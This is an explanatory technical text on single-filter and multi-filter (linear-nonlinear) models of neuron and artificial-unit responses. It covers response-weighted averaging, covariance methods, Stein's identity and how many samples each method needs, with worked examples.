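# Single-filter and linear explanations of neural network unit responses

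## Units, filters and static nonlinearities

A *unit* is an element of a neural network that turns an input into a single number, called its *response* to that input. In a brain, a unit is a neuron and its response is its firing rate. In an artificial network, a unit may be an artificial neuron, a channel in a vision network, or a latent, which is a variable that researchers train a second model to extract from the network's activity.

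The simplest account of a unit is that it compares every input with one fixed template, and its response depends only on how well they match. This account describes some units exactly, but no single template can explain a unit whose response depends on several templates at once. Neuroscientists developed ways to tell these cases apart while recording from the eye and the visual cortex. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of trained AI networks compute, face the same question, but they can read every weight of the units they study.

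### Inputs, filters and curves

An image or a sound can be written as a vector $x$ by listing its numbers in a fixed order, which makes it a point in a space with one axis per number. These spaces are large even in modest cases. In an example from *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001), a screen of 256 pixels in three colours is shown to a retinal neuron whose response depends on the last 15 frames, so each vector has 256 × 3 × 15 = 11,520 entries. Because the vector includes earlier frames, the neuron's memory of the stimulus appears as weights on those frames.

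A *filter* is a vector $w$ of weights, one for each entry of the input $x$. The dot product $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$ measures how well the input matches the filter. For example, a filter for a vertical edge has positive weights on one side of a line and equal negative weights on the other. Its dot product is zero for an evenly lit patch and large for a patch that is bright on the positive side and dark on the negative side.

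A *static nonlinearity* $f$ turns the dot product into a response. It is a fixed curve that assigns one response to each value of the dot product, regardless of what came earlier or of anything else in the input. Typical curves stay at zero up to a threshold, then climb, then level off. The whole model is

$$r = f(w \cdot x)$$

and neuroscientists call it a linear-nonlinear model, or LN model, with one filter. For a spiking neuron $r$ is an average rate, since the number of spikes varies from trial to trial. The length of $w$ has no meaning of its own: as Chichilnisky notes, one can double $w$ and halve the sensitivity of $f$ without changing any prediction. A filter is in effect a direction in input space.

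With several filters the model becomes

$$r = f(w_1 \cdot x, \; w_2 \cdot x, \; \dots, \; w_k \cdot x)$$

where $f$ now takes $k$ numbers and may add their squares, multiply them or divide one by another. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, call the set of all weighted sums of the filters the *relevant subspace*, and the set of directions perpendicular to it the irrelevant subspace. Adding an irrelevant pattern to an input changes none of the dot products, so it cannot change the response. The number of filters has to be the smallest that works, because any unit at all fits the formula if $k$ equals the number of entries in the input.

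*Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* (Rust, Schwartz and colleagues, 2005), a study of the primary visual cortex (V1), counts parts of a receptive field as separate filters only if their signals are combined after a nonlinear step. If a neuron merely adds the signal from a patch that prefers light to the signal from a patch that prefers dark, the two patches make up one filter with positive and negative weights. The paper also points out that the individual filters are not unique. Replacing $w_1$ and $w_2$ with their sum and difference, and adjusting $f$ to match, gives a model with the same responses. The data can therefore determine the subspace the filters span, but not a unique set of filters within it.

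### The geometry of equal responses

A unit with two input pixels and the filter $w = (1, -1)$ responds identically to the inputs (3, 1), (10, 8) and (0, −2), because each has a dot product of 2 with $w$. On a graph, these inputs lie on a straight line perpendicular to $w$. With three pixels the line becomes a plane, and with $N$ pixels it becomes a hyperplane, a flat sheet of $N - 1$ dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so it can be changed in 150,527 independent directions without changing the response of a single-filter unit. Images on the same sheet may look nothing alike. The curve $f$ only determines the response for each sheet, and many sheets can share the same response, as all those below a threshold do.

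Two kinds of neuron in the visual cortex make the contrast concrete. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described them in the 1960s. A *simple cell* responds to a bar or edge in one place and with one arrangement of light and dark. A *complex cell* responds to the right orientation wherever the light and dark bars fall within its part of the visual field. In the standard models that Rust and colleagues start from, the simple cell has one filter, whose output the cell squares if it is positive and sets to zero if it is negative. The complex cell has two filters, and its response is the sum of their squares:

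$$r = (w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$$

The complex cell's two filters are striped patterns offset from each other by a quarter of a cycle. If the cell is shown stripes of contrast $c$ at position $\varphi$, measured as an angle within the cycle, the filter outputs are, with suitable scaling, $c\cos\varphi$ and $c\sin\varphi$. The sum of their squares is $c^2$ for every $\varphi$, so sliding the stripes or swapping light and dark does not change the complex cell's response. The same swap can take a simple cell from its strongest response to no response.

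Inputs that produce the same response in the complex-cell model form a circle in the plane of $w_1$ and $w_2$, extended into a kind of cylinder along every direction that does not affect the response. With a single filter, inputs that produce the same response lie on flat, parallel sheets, so no choice of filter can reproduce the model's responses.

The one-filter and two-filter models are textbook simplifications of real cells. Rust and colleagues recovered one to three additional excitatory filters for every simple cell they recorded in macaques.

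### Linear, linear up to a curve, or confined to a few directions

People use "linear" for more than one of the claims below, and some of these claims are much stronger than others. The gradient in the table is the vector of rates at which the response changes with each input entry.

| Claim | Form | Gradient of the response |
|---|---|---|
| The response is linear | $r = w \cdot x + b$ | The same at every input |
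| The response is linear up to a static curve | $r = f(w \cdot x)$ | Always along $w$, though its size and sign can vary |
| The response depends on a few directions | $r = f(w_1 \cdot x, \dots, w_k \cdot x)$, with $k$ small | Varies in direction, within the relevant subspace |

Strict linearity rarely holds in biological neurons. Chichilnisky plotted spike rate against filter output for several hundred macaque and salamander retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals out of the eye. For the great majority of cells, the points fell on a curve rather than a straight line. A single filter could still describe these cells well, and its weights were as easy to interpret as those of a linear model.

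A test for strict linearity does not show how many filters a unit has. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) proposes a score for models that predict brain-imaging signals. The score is zero if the derivatives of the model's output are the same at every input, and it rises the more they vary. A simple-cell model would score above zero because its gradient changes in size, even though that gradient is always a multiple of its single filter $w$.

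A better match does not always produce a larger response, even in a unit with one filter. Consider exclusive or (XOR), the logical function of two binary inputs $a$ and $b$ that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, proves that no weighted sum with a threshold computes it. Each input alone would have to reach a threshold above zero, yet the two together would have to fall short of it. One filter is enough if the curve applied to its output rises and then falls, because XOR is 0, 1 and 0 when $a + b$ is 0, 1 and 2. A unit that squares the output of one filter is another example. The averaging method fails on this unit because opposite inputs drive it equally and cancel in the average.

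### The choice of input coordinates

Each of these claims describes the response as a function of $x$, so whether it holds can depend on the choice of $x$. An invertible linear change of coordinates does not affect whether it holds. If the new coordinates are $x' = Mx$ for an invertible matrix $M$, then a filter $w'$ on them gives $w' \cdot Mx = (M^{\mathsf T} w') \cdot x$, which is an ordinary filter on the old coordinates. For example, a single-filter unit is still single-filter when an image is described by the strengths of its component waves instead of by its pixels.

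A nonlinear change of input, however, can make a two-filter unit linear. Let $[u]_+$ equal $u$ when $u$ is positive and zero otherwise. Then $(w \cdot x)^2 = [w \cdot x]_+^2 + [-w \cdot x]_+^2$, and each term on the right is the response of a model simple cell. The complex cell is therefore the sum of four simple cells, with filters $w_1$, $-w_1$, $w_2$ and $-w_2$. It is strictly linear in the four simple-cell responses, with equal weights, but has two filters when the input is pixels.

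The fly's motion-sensitive neuron H1 is a biological example. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2005), in *Features and dimensions*, object to treating velocity as the stimulus for such a neuron, because the eye receives only light intensities and the brain has to compute velocity from them. Even the intensities at two points in space over fifty time steps make 100 numbers. In the classic correlator model of motion detection, the velocity estimate is $s_1s_4 - s_2s_3$, where each $s$ is the output of a filter on those numbers, so the model has four relevant directions. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) instead takes the velocity of the moving pattern as the input to H1, and describes the neuron by one filter over recent velocity followed by a nonlinear function. This uses fewer filters, but the analysis then lets the filter depend on the local contrast of the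 scene, which is not part of the velocity input.

The freedom to choose coordinates can make the claim empty, because every unit is linear when its own response is the only coordinate. A report of one filter is therefore informative only if the coordinates have some independent justification. Chichilnisky advises using quantities that the neuron's inputs represent roughly linearly. For a cell that sums local motion signals, that would mean using random motion instead of random pixels. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006) point out in *Spike-triggered neural characterization* that a model built from grey stimuli cannot predict responses to colour, so a filter count applies only to the range of inputs that the experimenter tested.

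### Artificial units

In an artificial network the wiring itself supplies coordinates with a good justification. A standard unit takes the activations $h$ of the layer below, forms a weighted sum, adds a constant $b$ and applies a fixed activation function $\phi$:

$$r = \phi(w \cdot h + b)$$

This is a single-filter model with $f(u) = \phi(u + b)$, and it holds exactly, for every input. (Gated units, which multiply two filter outputs, are an exception.)

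The picture changes once one asks about the pixels. Each entry of $h$ is itself a curve applied to a weighted sum, so a second-layer unit has the form

$$r = \phi\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\phi(v_j \cdot x + c_j) + b\Big)$$

and in general it depends on every direction $v_j$ to which it gives weight. Units in the first layer have one filter in pixels by construction. Deeper units have one only by special arrangement, for example if the $v_j$ all lie along the same line. Language models are no different in this respect. The network replaces each token, a word or piece of a word, by a vector, and later layers mix vectors from many positions, so a deep unit seldom has a single filter over the tokens.

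Retinal models have converged on a similar structure. According to *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a common model for responses to flashed photographs applies filters, rectifies their outputs, takes a second weighted sum and passes the result through a final nonlinearity. Models of responses to natural scenes that change over time seem to need at least three layers.

### White noise, covariance and eigenvectors

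An experimenter who cannot read the weights has to find the filters from inputs and responses alone, and needs inputs that favour no direction. *White noise* is a random input whose components are independent and have equal variance. In Gaussian white noise, each component is drawn from a bell curve, and on a screen the result looks like a flickering checkerboard. Samengo and Gollisch emphasise that the probability of a Gaussian white-noise input depends only on its length as a vector, so the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. Noise that makes each pixel black or white at random is also white, but its inputs lie at the corners of a cube, so it favours some directions over others.

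The *covariance matrix* $C$ describes the spread of such a cloud. Its entry for components $i$ and $j$ is the average product of their deviations from their means. The diagonal entries are the variances, and the others show which components rise and fall together. The variance along a unit vector $u$ is $u^{\mathsf T} C u$. For white noise, this variance is the same in every direction. Most other clouds are spread out like a stretched ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's perpendicular axes are the *eigenvectors* of $C$, and the variance along each axis is its *eigenvalue*. If two pixels each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with variance 3, and (1, −1), with variance 1, so the pixels mostly brighten and darken together.

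The averaging and covariance methods both compare the distribution of all noise inputs with the distribution of the inputs that drove the unit. If the noise is Gaussian, the two distributions have the same variance along every direction that does not affect the unit's response. The averaging method measures the shift in the mean between them, and the covariance method measures the change in variance.

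### From system identification to trained networks

The noise probe predates its use on neurons. Naka and Korenberg (online 2009), in *White-noise analysis in visual neuroscience*, trace it to Norbert Wiener, who proposed in 1938 to identify an unknown system by feeding it Gaussian white noise and expressing its output as a series of increasingly complicated terms. The number of terms grows quickly. An input with 48 entries has 48 linear weights, 1,176 distinct pairwise products and 19,600 triple products, and Schwartz and colleagues observe that the thresholds and saturation of real neurons tend to require many terms. The LN model instead limits the number of directions and allows almost any curve.

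Physiologists applied noise methods to auditory neurons in the 1960s and to the retina in the early 1970s. By 1987 Jones and Palmer were using noise to map the filters of simple cells, and the next year de Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek introduced the covariance approach in the fly. In *Isolation of Relevant Visual Features from Random Stimuli for Cortical Complex Cells*, Touryan, Lau and Dan (2002) used random bars to analyse the responses of complex cells in the cat.

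The artificial unit has a separate origin. The unit that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943 fired when the number of active excitatory inputs reached a threshold, but a single active inhibitory input could veto the output. Dehghani explains that the weighted sum with a threshold is a later generalisation, which reproduces the veto only if the negative weights are large enough. Researchers have applied the noise methods to trained networks, where, unlike physiologists, they can repeat an input exactly, compute the gradient at any point, and compare a recovered filter with the weights.

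## Recovering one filter by averaging inputs

An experimenter can recover the filter of a single-filter unit by presenting Gaussian white noise, weighting each input by the response it evoked, and taking the mean. This *response-weighted average* points along the filter for almost any static nonlinearity, but it is zero for some, notably symmetric ones. For a spiking neuron, it is the mean of the inputs that preceded a spike, which physiologists call the spike-triggered average.

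### The procedure

The experimenter presents $n$ inputs of Gaussian white noise with mean zero, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and records the responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The response-weighted average is

$$a = \frac{\sum_i r_i x_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Dividing by the total response affects only the scale of $a$. Artificial units can have negative responses, so their total may be close to zero, and dividing by $n$ is safer. The average then estimates $E[r\,x]$, where $E$ is the mean over all possible noise inputs.

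The next step is to estimate the curve $f$. The experimenter computes $a \cdot x_i$ for every input, sorts the inputs into bins with nearly equal filter outputs, and takes the mean response in each bin. For a neuron that either fires or stays silent, this means dividing the number of inputs in each bin that led to a spike by the number presented. In *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli* (2004), Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues estimated both the filter and the curve of a simulated unit with 48 input entries from 20,000 inputs and 950 spikes. Measuring the response separately in every region of the 48-dimensional space would be impractical, because even two bins per entry would make $2^{48}$ regions, about 280 trillion.

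Chichilnisky notes that estimating the filter and the curve sometimes requires separate stretches of data. A filter partly fits the chance fluctuations in the data used to estimate it, so its output follows those responses slightly better than it would follow new ones.

For one macaque retinal ganglion cell, the average input before a spike was a short colour film. At 45 milliseconds before the spike, it showed a bright spot with a faint darker ring. Further back in time, it faded to grey at about 200 milliseconds before the spike, which gave the length of the cell's memory.

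Chichilnisky tested models of this kind on other cells by showing the same noise many times. For one cell, the model's predictions differed from the spike counts on the tenth showing by 0.384 spikes per time bin (root mean square). The mean of the nine earlier showings predicted those counts about as well, with an error of 0.382. For a second cell, the model's error was 0.499, compared with 0.465 for the mean of many showings, so the model did not capture some repeatable part of that cell's response.

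### Why the average points along the filter

Scale the filter $w$ to length 1 and write $u = w \cdot x$ for its output. Any input splits into a part along $w$ and a remainder perpendicular to it:

$$x = u\,w + x_\perp$$

If the noise is Gaussian and white, $u$ and $x_\perp$ are independent, and $x_\perp$ has mean zero. The response $f(u)$ does not depend on $x_\perp$. Therefore

$$E[r\,x] = E[u f(u)]\,w + E[f(u)]\,E[x_\perp] = E[u f(u)]\,w$$

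The perpendicular parts cancel and leave a multiple of $w$.

Chichilnisky's version of the proof pairs each input $u\,w + x_\perp$ with its mirror image $u\,w - x_\perp$. The two have the same length, so they are equally probable, and the same filter output, so they evoke the same mean response. Their sum is $2u\,w$. The argument needs only *radial symmetry*, which means that an input's probability depends on its length and not its direction. Inputs spread uniformly over a sphere would also work.

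Neither proof requires the experimenter to know $f$. Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, points out that $f$ need not be continuous. The only requirement on $f$ is that $E[u f(u)]$ is not zero.

If the unit has several filters, the same split shows that the average lies somewhere in the relevant subspace. For example, a unit with perpendicular filters $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length 1 and the response

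$$r = \max(0, w_1 \cdot x) + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$$

has the average $w_1/2$, in which $w_2$ leaves no trace. A clean, interpretable average is therefore compatible with any number of further filters.

### Average inputs and average gradients

For Gaussian white noise with variance 1, the average input also equals an average gradient:

$$E[r\,x] = E[\nabla r]$$

This is *Stein's identity*. To derive it for a single variable, let $p(u)$ be the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its slope is $p'(u) = -u\,p(u)$. Integrating by parts gives

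$$\int u f(u)\,p(u)\,du = \int f'(u)\,p(u)\,du$$

because $p$ falls to zero faster than any reasonable $f$ grows. Applying the same step to each entry of $x$ gives the identity for vectors.

For a single-filter unit, the gradient is $f'(u)\,w$, so the identity gives $E[r\,x] = E[f'(u)]\,w$. The vector $E[r\,x]$ is long if the response mostly rises with $u$, and short if rises and falls cancel.

The identity does not assume a single filter, so even for a unit deep in a trained network, the response-weighted average of noise images equals the mean of the unit's gradients at those images. A researcher who has the network can compute either quantity, but a physiologist can usually measure only the response-weighted average.

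The two sides can disagree when the response jumps. For example, a unit that responds 1 when $u > 0$ and 0 otherwise has zero gradient everywhere except at the jump, where the gradient does not exist, so averaging the gradients that software computes gives zero. The response-weighted average is about $0.4\,w$, which still recovers the filter because noise inputs on either side of the jump produce different responses.

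### A straight line through a curved response

Least-squares regression approximates the response by $b + v \cdot x$, choosing $b$ and $v$ to minimize the mean squared error. If the input entries are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the best weights are $v = E[r\,x]$, which is also what response-weighted averaging estimates. *Neural Encoding II* (2000), a draft textbook chapter, states that for white noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best linear filter is the spike-triggered average multiplied by the mean firing rate and divided by $\sigma^2$.

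A linear regression can therefore find the right filter for a unit that is far from linear. Its predictions will still be wrong. Take the rectified unit $r = \max(0, u)$, with $w$ of length 1. The gradient is $w$ for half of the inputs and zero for the other half, so

$$E[r\,x] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w$$

The mean response is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399, and the best-fitting straight line is $0.399 + 0.5u$. The line gives 1.40 at $u = 2$, where the response is 2, and −0.60 at $u = -2$, where the response is 0.

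The mean of $r^2$ is 0.5, so the variance of the response is $0.5 - 0.399^2 = 0.341$. The line accounts for $0.5^2 = 0.25$ of this, or about 73%. The single-filter model accounts for all of the variance. Binning the responses against the filter output would recover the remaining 27% without adding another filter.

The gap can be far wider if the unit responds only when $u$ exceeds 2, so that $r = \max(0, u - 2)$. About 2.3% of noise inputs then drive it. The average still points exactly along $w$, but the best straight line explains only about 9% of the variance. The share of variance that a linear fit leaves unexplained therefore does not indicate how many filters the unit has.

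### Correlated Gaussian inputs

A theorem that Julian Bussgang published in 1952, which Paninski names as apparently the earliest result of this kind, extends the method to Gaussian noise that is not white. If $u$ and $v$ are jointly Gaussian signals with mean zero, then

$$E[f(u)\,v] = \kappa\,E[u\,v]$$

where the constant $\kappa$ depends on $f$ and on the variance of $u$ but not on $v$. In other words, passing one signal through a static curve only rescales its correlations with other signals. Letting $v$ be each input entry in turn gives

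$$E[r\,x] = \kappa\,C\,w$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Multiplying the average by the inverse matrix $C^{-1}$ recovers the direction of $w$. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, derive the same correction from Stein's identity, which for correlated Gaussian inputs becomes $E[r\,x] = C\,E[\nabla r]$.

Take again two pixels with variance 2 and covariance 1, and a unit that uses only the first pixel, so $w = (1, 0)$. The uncorrected average is proportional to $Cw = (2, 1)$. The second pixel gets half the weight of the first merely because the two tend to brighten together. Here

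$$C^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying by it turns (2, 1) back into (1, 0).

An equivalent method is *whitening*. The experimenter finds a matrix $M$ that makes the transformed inputs $Mx$ white, then computes the average in the new coordinates. Chichilnisky notes that multiplying the result by the transpose of $M$, not its inverse, gives the weights on the original inputs.

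The correction amplifies sampling noise. Along an eigenvector of $C$ with variance $\lambda$, the random error in the average is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and the correction divides it by $\lambda$, leaving an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The error along a direction with variance 0.01 is therefore ten times that along a direction with variance 1. In photographs the low-variance directions are mostly fine detail, so a corrected filter can look speckled. More data reduces the speckle. But natural images are not Gaussian, so the corrected average can point in the wrong direction however much data there is.

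### Responses that average to zero

The response-weighted average of the inputs is zero for the single-filter unit $r = (w \cdot x)^2$, since opposite inputs produce the same response and cancel. Stein's identity gives the same result because the gradient, $2(w \cdot x)\,w$, points along $w$ as often as against it.

Dehghani simulated 120,000 Gaussian inputs to two kinds of unit. The average had a correlation of 0.990 with the true filter for a unit whose response rose with the filter output, but 0.061 for a unit with a symmetric response. The covariance method can recover the filter in the symmetric case.

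Symmetry is the most common cause of a vanishing average, but not the only one. The curve $f(u) = u^3 - 3u$ rises, falls and rises again, and it gives opposite responses to opposite inputs, but $E[u f(u)] = E[u^4] - 3E[u^2] = 3 - 3 = 0$ when $u$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Changing the contrast of the noise makes this average nonzero and recovers the filter, but no change in contrast does so for a symmetric response.

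A flat average is therefore not evidence that a unit ignores its input, since it is equally consistent with a highly selective unit that responds the same way to a pattern and its negative.

### Other noise, and units with memory

Experimenters often prefer noise in which each pixel is either black or white, because it has higher contrast and drives neurons harder. Such noise lacks radial symmetry, however, and two pixels are enough to show the consequence. Let each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $w = (2, 1)$. The four possible inputs have these filter outputs:

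| Input | $w \cdot x$ |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 |

If the unit fires whenever the filter's output exceeds 2, only (1, 1) makes it fire, and the average points along (1, 1). If it fires whenever the output exceeds 0, (1, 1) and (1, −1) make it fire equally, and the average points along (1, 0). Neither average points in the filter's true direction, and more data would not correct the error.

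Paninski proves that for any input distribution without radial symmetry, there is some curve $f$ for which the average converges to the wrong direction. Simoncelli and colleagues show this bias with a smooth, S-shaped curve and two common kinds of noise. One lights or darkens a single pixel at a time, and the other draws each pixel's value from a uniform distribution.

Chichilnisky notes that averaging still recovers the filter's direction with black-and-white noise if the unit is linear or half-rectified. If the unit in the table responds with $\max(0, w \cdot x)$, the average is $\tfrac{1}{4}[3\,(1, 1) + 1\,(1, -1)] = (1, 0.5)$, which is parallel to $w$. This works because $\max(0, u) = (u + |u|)/2$, and the symmetric part $|u|$ contributes nothing when $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely. The result does not hold in general for units with a nonzero threshold. Black-and-white noise is also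 acceptable if the neuron's inputs sum over many successive flickers, because such sums are nearly Gaussian.

The method also requires the nonlinearity to be static. In *What causes a neuron to spike?*, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall simulated a neuron that accumulates input current, leaks it with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and resets to zero after each spike. Between spikes, it has one known filter, a decaying exponential. Although the input was Gaussian white noise, the spike-triggered average was not exponential and decayed at the wrong rate. The reset caused this by erasing the effect of all current that arrived before the last spike, so the neuron's response to a given input depends on when it last fired. A feedforward network has no such memory, but a recurrent unit that carries state from one input to the next can violate the assumption in the same way.

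### How many inputs the average needs

With a finite sample the perpendicular parts of the inputs do not cancel completely. For white noise with $d$ entries of variance 1, each of the $d - 1$ directions perpendicular to $w$ contributes an error of variance $E[r^2]/n$. The error adds up over directions, while the useful part of the average keeps the length $|E[u f(u)]|$. The angle $\theta$ between the estimate and the true filter is therefore roughly given by

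$$\tan\theta \approx \frac{1}{|E[u f(u)]|}\sqrt{\frac{(d-1)\,E[r^2]}{n}}$$

For the rectified unit this is $\sqrt{2(d-1)/n}$. Typical angles for three input sizes are:

| Input | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 entries | 5.5° | 1.8° | 0.6° |
| 3,072 entries (32 × 32 colour image) | 38° | 14° | 4.5° |
| 150,528 entries (224 × 224 colour image) | 80° | 60° | 29° |

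A random direction in a large space would be at about 90° to the true filter. Ten thousand samples are enough to estimate a filter with 48 entries accurately, but give almost no information about a filter for a full-sized image. The number of samples has to grow in proportion to the number of entries to keep the angle between the estimated and true filters the same.

Two adjustments make better use of the data. The first is to subtract the mean response before averaging, which replaces $E[r^2]$ in the formula with the variance of $r$. If a rectified unit has a constant 10 added to its response, skipping this step multiplies the number of samples required by more than 200. The second is to fit the full regression instead of relying on the noise being white on average. When samples far outnumber entries, only the variance that the linear fit leaves unexplained then contributes to the error.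 For the rectified unit, this is 0.091 instead of 0.5, a reduction by a factor of about 5.5.

Paninski gives the corresponding result for spiking neurons. With $N$ spikes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the angular error in radians approaches

$$\frac{\sigma}{|m|}\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

where $m$ is the mean filter output among the inputs that led to a spike. The result holds for a fixed $d$ as $N$ grows, so it is reliable only when spikes far outnumber entries. Sharpee and colleagues measure error by how far the overlap between the true and estimated filters falls short of 1, and this shortfall shrinks as $1/N$. The two rates agree, because for small angles the shortfall is half the square of the angle.

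Each input in Chichilnisky's colour display has 11,520 entries. If the inputs before a spike lie on average one standard deviation along the filter, so that $|m| = \sigma$, reducing the error to 0.1 radians (about 6°) would require about 1.15 million spikes. A neuron firing ten times a second would take 32 hours to produce them.

Physiologists therefore have to limit the number of entries, usually by making the pixels larger. According to Simoncelli and colleagues, large pixels give a coarse filter, but small ones add entries and lower the contrast that reaches the neuron, so it fires less. A researcher can present millions of inputs to an artificial unit, which does not tire, but the last row of the table shows that even a million may be too few.

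The same formula explains why nearly symmetric responses are difficult in practice. The unit $r = (u + 0.1)^2$ has a non-zero average, $0.2\,w$, so the method works in principle, but it needs about 38 times as many samples as it does for the rectified unit to reach the same accuracy.

Even a perfectly symmetric unit produces a nonzero average in a finite sample. For $r = u^2$ with 3,072 entries and 100,000 samples, chance alone gives the average a length of about 0.30, compared with a true length of 0.5 for the rectified unit. A simple check is to split the samples in half and average each half separately. The two averages will point in similar directions if they reflect a real filter, and will be nearly perpendicular if they are only noise.

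## Finding several filters from covariance

The inputs that drive a unit can have the same mean as all the inputs presented but a different spread. For example, the response-weighted average of a model complex cell is zero, but the inputs that drive the cell lie further out in both directions along its two filters than noise usually does. The *response-weighted covariance* measures the spread along every direction, so it can reveal several filters. For spiking neurons, physiologists call it the spike-triggered covariance.

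### The procedure

The experimenter presents Gaussian white noise with variance 1, records the responses, and computes the response-weighted average $a$. The response-weighted covariance is

$$C_r = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,(x_i - a)(x_i - a)^{\mathsf T}}{\sum_i r_i}$$

The next step is to subtract the covariance of all the inputs, which for this noise is the identity matrix $I$, and find the eigenvalues of $C_r - I$. Eigenvalues near zero belong to directions along which the driving inputs have about the same variance as the noise. The eigenvectors of the outlying eigenvalues lie in the relevant subspace, as does the average. The number of filters found is the dimension of the space they span.

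Samengo and Gollisch prove this by extending the mirror-image argument for the average. For any direction $v$ perpendicular to every filter, they pair each input with the same input with the sign of its $v$ component flipped. The two inputs are again equally probable and produce the same response. The product of the $v$ component and any perpendicular component cancels within each pair. Among the driving inputs, $v$ is therefore uncorrelated with every direction perpendicular to it, so $v$ is an eigenvector of $C_r$. If the noise is Gaussian, the eigenvalue of $v$ is exactly 1.

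For correlated Gaussian noise with covariance $C$, Samengo and Gollisch find the eigenvectors of $C^{-1}C_r$. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the driving inputs divided by the variance of all inputs along the same direction. Dividing by a very small variance amplifies sampling error, as it does for the average. In one simulation with 20 entries, they discarded the 11 directions in which the noise had hardly any variance and still recovered both filters from the remaining nine.

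Artificial units can have negative responses, so the total in the denominator may be close to zero. The matrix $E[r\,(xx^{\mathsf T} - I)]$ avoids the division. It also measures spread about zero instead of about $a$, which changes the eigenvalues but keeps the outlying eigenvectors in the relevant subspace.

### Average curvature

This matrix has a simple meaning. The *Hessian* of the response, written $\nabla^2 r$, is the matrix of its second derivatives, and describes how the gradient changes from one input to the next. For Gaussian white noise with variance 1,

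$$E[r\,(xx^{\mathsf T} - I)] = E[\nabla^2 r]$$

The proof applies Stein's identity, $E[x_i\,g] = E[\partial g/\partial x_i]$, twice. Setting $g = x_j r$ gives

$$E[x_i x_j r] = \delta_{ij}\,E[r] + E\!\left[x_j \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Applying the identity to the last term turns it into $E[\partial^2 r/\partial x_i \partial x_j]$, and moving $\delta_{ij}\,E[r]$ to the left-hand side completes the proof.

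The result limits how many outlying eigenvalues a unit can produce. If $r = f(w_1 \cdot x, \dots, w_k \cdot x)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla^2 r = \sum_{a,b} f_{ab}\, w_a w_b^{\mathsf T}$$

where $f_{ab}$ is the second derivative of $f$ with respect to its $a$th and $b$th arguments. Multiplying this matrix by any vector perpendicular to all the filters gives zero. That holds at every input, so it holds for the mean. The mean Hessian therefore has rank at most $k$, meaning that it has at most $k$ eigenvalues other than zero. Measuring the spread about $a$ adds no further directions, because

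$$C_r - I = \frac{E[\nabla^2 r]}{E[r]} - a a^{\mathsf T}$$

and $a$ is in the relevant subspace already.

Software that differentiates a network of rectified units twice returns zero, because all the curvature lies at the corners. Averaging computed gradients similarly gives zero for a response that jumps. The response-weighted covariance captures the curvature at the corners. For a single rectified unit, $E[r\,(u^2 - 1)]$ is 0.399, the height of the bell curve where the slope jumps from 0 to 1.

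### Units with known filters

The table gives exact results for five units whose filters lie along the first few coordinates. Every direction it omits has a weighted mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Response | Weighted mean | Variance about that mean | Mean square about zero | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ | 0 | 2 along $x_1$, 2 along $x_2$ | the same | 2 |
| $\max(0, x_1)$ | 1.25 along $x_1$ | 0.43 along $x_1$ | 2 along $x_1$ | 1 |
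| $e^{x_1}$ | 1 along $x_1$ | 1 everywhere | 2 along $x_1$ | 1 |
| $\max(0, x_1) + x_2^2$ | 0.36 along $x_1$ | 1.16 along $x_1$, 2.43 along $x_2$ | 1.29 along $x_1$, 2.43 along $x_2$ | 2 |
| $1 + \text{sign}(x_1x_2x_3)$ | 0 | 1 everywhere | 1 everywhere | 3 |

The unit in the top row is the model complex cell, whose mean response is 2. Along $x_1$, $E[r\,x_1^2] = E[x_1^4] + E[x_1^2]\,E[x_2^2] = 3 + 1 = 4$, and dividing by the mean response gives a variance of 2. The same holds along $x_2$. Along $x_3$ the variance is 2/2 = 1, because $x_3$ has no influence on the response.

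For the rectified unit $\max(0, x_1)$, the mean square is 2 and the variance is $2 - 1.25^2 = 0.43$. Both differ clearly from 1, even though the unit has only one filter. The outlying eigenvector is parallel to the average, so it adds no new dimension. An experimenter looking for a second filter can remove the component along the average from every input before computing the covariance, as Rust and colleagues did. For this unit, the variance is then 1 in every remaining direction.

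The same unit shows why a good quadratic fit isn't evidence for a second filter. The best-fitting quadratic is $0.199 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.199\,x_1^2$, which gives 2.00 at $x_1 = 2$ and almost 0 at $x_1 = -2$. It explains about 97% of the variance of the response, compared with 73% for the best straight line. The squared term improves the fit, but it uses the same filter as the linear term.

A single-filter unit can have an outlying eigenvalue even when its average is zero. Averaging failed for the symmetric unit that Dehghani simulated, but the leading covariance direction had a correlation of 0.989 with the true filter.

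With the exponential unit, weighting by the response shifts the bell curve along $x_1$ without changing its width, so the variance about the mean stays at 1. Samengo and Gollisch give this as a case where the covariance alone misses a relevant direction. They recommend including the average in the estimated subspace, and suggest computing the matrix both about the mean and about zero as a check. Here the mean square about zero is 2, which reveals the filter.

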